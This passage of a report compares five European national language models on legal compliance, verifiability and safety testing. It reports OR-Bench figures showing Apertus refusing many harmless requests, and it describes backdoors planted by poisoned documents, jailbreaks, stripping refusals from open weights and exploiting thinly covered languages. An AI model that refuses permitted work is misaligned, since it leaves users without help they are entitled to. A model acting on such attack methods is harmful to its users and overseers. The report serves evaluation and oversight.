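The rule has also led to a claim that GPT-NL is the only language model to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. CIO Platform Nederland's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) repeats this claim from a story on the technology site Tweakers. But a copyright licence is not a lawful basis for using personal data. A publisher can license an article, but it cannot consent on behalf of the people named in it, and news archives are full of names. GPT-NL may well have another lawful basis for using those names, but so may its rivals. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a developer's legitimate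 interest can justify training on personal data, and it left regulators to judge each case. Proving that GPT-NL is the only compliant model would require showing that all the others, including Apertus, fail to comply. GPT-NL has a much stronger claim to being unusually careful about copyright.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy that respects opt-outs, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the timetable in the Act, these duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission's power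 to enforce them with fines began on 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The duties differ across the five projects. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, an organisation that adapts someone else's model counts as the developer of a new one only if the extra training takes more than a third of the original computation. ILSP and the Polish consortium used far less than that. The guidelines also set a rough minimum of 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model, and the largest GPT-SW3 took only about 8 × 10²². GPT-NL and Apertus are above the minimum but below 10²⁵, above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

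The Swiss team has published a training summary on the Commission's template. It has also voluntarily published a document on transparency and copyright under the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to demonstrate compliance. In 2025 Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that the team had designed its filters to make Apertus comply with the Act's data provisions. Xu and colleagues are more cautious and do not claim that their practices or documents are legally sufficient.

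### How Apertus scored on documentation

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Germany's state-owned printing company Bundesdruckerei, compared the documentation of 39 models. It asked 21 questions about each, nearly all derived from the form that accompanies the Code of Practice. A model could earn up to two points per question for information on its developer's website, in its model card or in technical papers. Apertus 70B came first with 38 of 42 points and Apertus 8B second with 32. Eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft shared third place with 31, and the average was 26.9.

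The result arguably understates how much the Swiss team disclosed about the 70B model. Apertus 70B missed four points, two of them because its developer had not signed the Code of Practice. In this sample, only Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had. Dalerci and colleagues found no information about the energy used in training for 85% of the models, while the Swiss team puts the figure for Apertus 1.0 at roughly 5 gigawatt-hours. However, Apertus 8B scored six points less than the 70B model, even though the same team documented both in the same report. That suggests the scores depend partly on how developers present the details.

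MÖVE did not cover the other four national models. It also measures how much developers document, so a developer could earn full marks for a detailed but false account.

### Can anyone match the weights to the data?

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that if the Swiss team had quietly added a dataset that is not on its list, users would have no practical way to find out. All four authors work at ETH Zurich, which co-leads Apertus, and Florian Tramèr advised on the first version.

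Outsiders can't verify a large language model by retraining it and comparing the weights, although a similar check works for open-source software, which users can rebuild from its published code and compare bit by bit with the official copy. Training varies slightly from run to run, so the same code and data produce different weights each time, and a mismatch wouldn't prove that a project had misreported either one. Retraining is also expensive. Repeating the training of Apertus 1.0 would take about 9 million GPU hours, judging by the team's energy estimate.

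Reading the training data also cannot establish whether someone deliberately planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. A few poisoned documents among trillions of tokens can create one, and an attacker can disguise them. Even if someone found such a document, the developer could say it was crawled from a website in good faith.

Training can depart from the plan by accident, and outsiders know of one case because the Apertus 1.5 team reported it. In its first attempt at the 8B model, the team left out English quality web text, mathematics and code because the files were scattered across personal directories and the launch scripts found only some of them. The model's text skills declined, and the team started again.

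The finished models sometimes claim that another company made them, especially in less widely used languages. The team checked its post-training data and found nothing that would teach them to say this. It suspects the cause is text written by other models, which can pass on traits even after developers have removed every mention of its source. Zingg and colleagues see a general weakness here, since a team can publish machine-written training text, but the model that wrote it may be closed.

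They also think openness can help attackers. Anyone with the weights can cheaply train away a model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall a faulty version. Attackers can also use published data to find languages that the safety training covers thinly, in which harmful requests are more likely to succeed. This is a particular concern for Apertus, which has more than 1,000 languages. Openness also creates a legal risk, because copyright owners can search an open dataset for evidence that is much harder to get from a developer that keeps its data secret.

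Zingg and colleagues still find uses for openness. Users can check a file's digital fingerprint to confirm that they have the official weights, read the code for suspicious steps, and search the training data for benchmark questions, which would expose inflated scores. They can also repeat part of the training and see whether they get roughly the same result. A well-equipped institute could attempt this for Apertus 1.5, because the main further training of the 8B model started from public weights and took about 225,000 GPU hours, less than GPT-NL's whole run.

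Hardware may allow better checks. In attested training, a protected part of the processor signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's developer. So far the method has worked only for small models and fine-tuning. The public could verify the record only if the code and data were public, so projects like Apertus would benefit most.

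Openness also protects users from losing access. In 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such controls could not cut off an office that runs Apertus or PLLuM on its own machines. Running a model locally requires only its weights, and Zingg and colleagues suggest that an open-weight release may be the best choice for users who mainly want to host and adapt a model. They add that downloaded models go out of date, so a country that cannot train new ones still depends on others to do so.

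The Apertus team justifies openness more by reuse than by verification. Xu and colleagues argue that institutions unable to train a model from scratch can build on the Swiss recipes, and that public administrations need a model whose behaviour is fixed and documented. The team has also published the charter of values it trains the model towards, so users who disagree with a principle can see what to change. Fifteen outside organisations tested version 1.5 a month before its release, and one of them, OnPrem.ai, found a faulty setting that let the 70B model invent the result of a tool it had called. The testers needed only the weights. The data and recipes are more useful to other developers, who can reuse them without having to prove exactly how Apertus was made.

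## What have the projects done to make their models safe?

The five teams have mostly guarded against different harms. The Swiss team tested whether Apertus would show bias, use toxic language, give false answers or help with crimes or weapons. The Polish consortium worked to make PLLuM's answers less harmful and more balanced. ILSP and AI Sweden warned users that Meltemi and GPT-SW3 could produce offensive or false text. GPT-NL's main published safeguard protects the publishers whose articles the model was trained on.

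Some AI researchers also worry that people could lose control of advanced systems that pursue their own aims. Apertus appears to be the only one of the five whose makers have addressed this in writing. Article 10 of its charter requires that humans keep final control and that the model not develop or express interests of its own, including self-preservation and power-seeking. The team's published safety tests don't cover this. The gap matters little today, because Xu and colleagues did not design version 1.5 to carry out long tasks on its own, and it cannot yet combine its thinking mode with using outside tools. They plan to fix that in the next generation, which would make such a test more useful.

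### The Apertus charter

The Swiss AI Charter is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles. The team wrote it for the first Apertus models in August 2025, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism. Most of it would suit a chatbot in any country. The model should put accuracy before style, admit when it doesn't know, refuse to help with violence and send people to a qualified doctor or lawyer when they need one.

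Other parts are recognisably Swiss. The model should prefer consensus to winner-takes-all outcomes, local solutions to central ones and gradual steps to abrupt change. These are political preferences, but the same article also requires the model to present information neutrally. If someone asks whether a country should centralise its hospitals, the model can hardly favour local solutions and stay neutral. Under a separate article, when values conflict, the model should admit it, avoid known harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, and explain any compromise.

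After writing the charter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory, how far chatbots should follow each article. Among respondents who were not neutral, agreement ranged from 92.6% for the article on professional advice to 99.4% for those on response quality and sound reasoning. The team gives the average as 97.3%, although the 11 published rates average about 96%. Support was very high, but few people would object to a chatbot being accurate or polite, and respondents did not choose between competing drafts. They ranked the article on collective decisions, the most Swiss of them, among the less important ones. The team has said it will open the charter to wider participation.

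For version 1.0, the team used the charter in training on questions about controversial topics. Several models wrote answers to each question, and a judge model, whose instructions included the full charter, scored them from 1 to 9. It then compared the five best answers in pairs. Training made Apertus more likely to give high-ranking answers. For uncontroversial questions, the team used a ready-made scoring model without the charter.

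The judge was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team checked it by having the same model write progressively worse versions of a good answer and testing whether its scores fell. This shows that the judge can detect answers it has made worse, but not that Swiss readers would agree with its scores on a disputed question.

### Why the two sizes of Apertus 1.5 differ

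The team first trained both sizes of Apertus 1.5 with direct preference optimisation, which takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. The 8B model generated its own answers during training, and a newer Qwen model scored how helpful they were. This method alone made the 70B model's replies short and brittle, so the team first trained that model on about 246,000 ready-made pairs of answers from 24 other models. A larger Qwen model had scored those answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following.

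Only the 8B model then received a dedicated charter stage:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A Qwen judge reads the answer alongside the charter and writes feedback on how to improve it.
3. The team adds the feedback to the prompt and calculates how likely the model would now be to choose each word of its original answer.
4. Training moves the model towards those probabilities when it sees the prompt without the feedback.

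The team used 8,354 English safety prompts for this. The run took two hours on 128 GPUs, or 256 GPU hours, about a thousandth of the GPU time used for the main further training of the 8B model.

The team skipped the stage for the 70B model because the model got worse at mathematics in trials. After the release, the team traced the problem to a mismatch in tokenizer settings between two training runs. With the settings corrected, the stage improved the 70B model's charter score by only 2.4%, so skipping it has probably made little difference to users.

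The scores for the released models also suggest that most of the improvement came from general preference alignment. The charter score is based on how often a judge prefers a model's answers, adjusted for length. The 8B model's score rose from 34.3% to 56.8% during preference alignment, and then to 66.7% in the charter stage. The 70B model reached 72.2% without a charter stage.

Apertus aims at digital sovereignty, so it is odd that a Chinese model, Qwen, interprets the Swiss charter. The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. This aligned the model better with the charter, scoring 73.2% against 67.4% with Qwen as the judge, but lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, and the team chose Qwen. The team published the judge's instructions, so outsiders can at least see this choice, and anyone who prefers self-criticism can repeat the stage that way.

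### Safety scores

Xu and colleagues compared both generations of Apertus on the same safety benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (avoiding social stereotypes) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 | Higher |
| ToxiGen (recognising veiled hate speech) | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 | Higher |
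| HarmBench (harmful requests that succeed) | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 | Lower |
| PolyGloToxicityPrompts (toxic output in several languages) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 | Lower |
| RealToxicityPrompts (toxic output in English) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Lower |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 56.7 | No set direction |

The new version improved most on BBQ and ToxiGen, two of the three safety benchmarks the team consulted while developing its alignment. On the benchmarks the team held back as a check, fewer harmful requests succeeded, but both measures of toxic output got slightly worse. The new version is therefore only somewhat safer on the held-back benchmarks, which are the better guide to how the models behave in new situations.

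ToxiGen scores also depend heavily on how a team runs the test. In the report on version 1.0, Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported a score of 80.2% for the 8B model, ten points higher than Xu and colleagues later reported for the same model. Compared with the 80.2% figure, the new 8B model has barely improved.

HarmBench combines plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts that people have written to get around a model's refusals. The 8B model now complies with 1.3% of the plain requests, down from 16.2%, but 31.5% of the jailbreaks still work. On the whole benchmark, Qwen3.5 9B complied with 1.6% of requests and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B with 39.2%. Images are another weak point: in a test of harmful requests that come with a picture, 38% succeeded against the 8B model and 28.5% against the 70B, compared with 18% to 25% for three of the four similar-sized models tested.

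The new models have become much more cautious, sometimes about harmless requests. OR-Bench measures this with questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as which cleaning products must not be mixed. On its hardest questions, the 8B model refused 3.6% after instruction tuning and 81.5% by the end of training. The 70B model's refusals rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these questions deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final rate. Nearly all of the 8B model's increase came during preference alignment, when the judge scored only helpfulness, and the charter stage added only 2.5 points. An office whose files describe violence or abuse may want to check how often Apertus refuses to work with them.

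Apertus also still invents facts. The new 70B model answered 59.6% of short factual questions falsely and 23.3% correctly, and refused the rest. Version 1.0 had answered 54% falsely. The new models are far better at recognising questions about things that do not exist. The 8B model declined to answer 87% of questions about made-up names, up from 27%. Liip told Swissinfo that, in its chatbot, version 1.5 is more likely to decline to answer when it lacks information. Apertus is still unsafe to use as a reference work unless it has documents to consult.

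Some outside research on these failures depends on Apertus being open. Researchers publish studies of the models' internal workings on a public platform called Apertus Claritas. One group trained a small program to detect invented facts from the 8B model's internal signals. Given an invented statement and a true one, it would rate the invented one as more suspect about 90% of the time. The Swiss team says it does not claim to understand the models' internal behaviour.

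### Bias

The first Apertus models reproduced gender and ethnic biases already present in large commercial systems, according to the Swissinfo article *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025). Publishing the training data makes it easier to look for the source of a bias but does not remove it. Apertus learned from a vast amount of web text, and the team's filters targeted toxic language and personal data rather than ordinary stereotypes.

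The team's own measurements are consistent with that finding. In the BBQ benchmark, a model answers questions where a stereotype suggests a conclusion that the text does not support. Hernández-Cano and colleagues scored the first 70B model at 67.4%, below Llama 3.3 70B at 72% and Qwen3-32B at 78.4%. They also ran a safety benchmark covering five categories of harm in 12 languages, which did not include German, French or Italian. Fairness was the 70B model's worst category in nine of the 12 languages.

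The new 70B model scored higher on BBQ than every other model in the team's comparison. The 8B model, which small offices are more likely to run because it needs less hardware, improved by only 2.4 points. BBQ also consists of multiple-choice questions in English. A canton that wants to use Apertus for letters or personnel files would need a test in its own language, with the kind of text it writes.

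### Tests before release

The Swiss team also tested every candidate version by hand, and a serious finding could have stopped the release. The tests covered:

- help with chemical, radiological and explosive weapons, and with military tactics
- cyberattacks, and instructions hidden in images
- propaganda and disinformation
- sexual abuse, especially of children
- harmful health advice
- false claims about private individuals

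The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is less widely used and has a different alphabet. For the most dangerous subjects, they also had to test copies of the models that no longer refused requests, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, as Zingg and colleagues also warn.

Even these copies gave no weapons instructions that were complete enough to use or that went beyond what is already on the web. The team considered home production of biological or nuclear weapons unrealistic because it requires specialised equipment or materials. Three outside organisations received early access: Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against such weapons; the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus; and the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland.

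Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that open models such as Apertus could help defend against faster, more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities. Orange Cyberdefense found Apertus less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models, partly because its output was too irregular for automation. That irregularity probably limits its value to defenders too.

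The models were less safe in Serbian. They refused fewer weapons requests, did not consistently warn users about harmful health advice, and sometimes accepted a false claim that a real person was facing a lawsuit. The team judged that these problems should not block the release. The report on version 1.0 had already described weaker medical warnings in less widely used languages. Five languages is a small sample for a model with more than 1,000, and the team acknowledges that it has not evaluated quality in most of the others.

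The team also reported no results from its manual tests on suicide and self-harm, because it could not be sure the tests measured the right thing. It ran out of time to add a benchmark on how people relate to chatbots. Outsiders can request the full review, but the exact test criteria are not public because they could help someone with bad intentions.

Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability rather than its alignment. This is a sensible reason to release a model that trails the leading ones, and it is more honest than relying on refusals that a user can remove. But the defence weakens as Apertus improves, so the team will have to make the case again for each new release. Scores for hazardous knowledge rose by about two points between versions, along with the models' general abilities.

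The acceptable-use policy is hard to enforce, because the team cannot see what people do with their copies of the model. The team also did not try to make version 1.0 resistant to jailbreaks, and left that to the organisations that run it. A canton that sets up its own chatbot therefore has to add its own filters and monitoring.

### PLLuM

The Polish team relied more on people than the Apertus team, which trained Apertus on other models' ratings. Kocoń and colleagues describe a collection of about 100,000 preference examples for training PLLuM. Annotators from varied backgrounds compared answers to Polish prompts, including provocative and controversial ones, and judged the answers for safety, balance and accuracy. This method captures the views of Polish speakers directly.

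The consortium also built a module that corrects PLLuM's output and filters out unsafe answers. Such a filter is separate from the model's weights. It can protect people who use a government service that includes it, but an organisation that downloads only the model has to supply its own.

NASK developed PLLuM in its AI Safety Research Center, which suggests that safety is a priority but is weak evidence of how the model behaves. The PLLuM project does not seem to have published scores on the safety benchmarks that the Apertus team used, so it is impossible to say which of the two models is safer.

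### GPT-SW3, Meltemi and GPT-NL

AI Sweden released GPT-SW3 in stages. From early 2023 it gave access only to organisations and individuals in Nordic language technology who could help test the models and report back. It opened them to everyone that November, citing uncertainty about foreign models' data and licences. AI Sweden warns in the model card that the models may produce stereotypes, hateful or sexual content and invented facts. A restricted period gives developers time to find problems while they can still withdraw a model, but AI Sweden does not appear to have published any safety scores from it.

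ILSP warns on the model card for Meltemi's base version that it has not aligned the model with human preferences, so the model may produce misleading, harmful or toxic text. For the chat version, ILSP reports in its paper that it took special care over alignment and the removal of toxic content. There appears to be no published test of how well this worked. The closest of ILSP's six Greek benchmarks is TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions, not toxicity. An organisation would have to test Meltemi before offering it to the public.

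The GPT-NL team has concentrated on keeping users from extracting licensed articles. This protects copyright and may also protect some of the people named in the articles, but it does not address bias or dangerous advice. The team also left preference alignment for later. The intended tasks reduce some of the risk, because a civil servant who uses GPT-NL to summarise a report or simplify a letter can check the result against the original.

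TNO also has more control than the other four developers over who uses its model, because organisations have to request the weights and sign a licence. It can turn down an applicant or take legal action over misuse, but it cannot easily monitor a model that runs on a customer's own machines. TNO does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of GPT-NL. The trial with Gem makes an evaluation more urgent, because residents can type anything into a municipal chatbot and usually have no source document to check its answers against.
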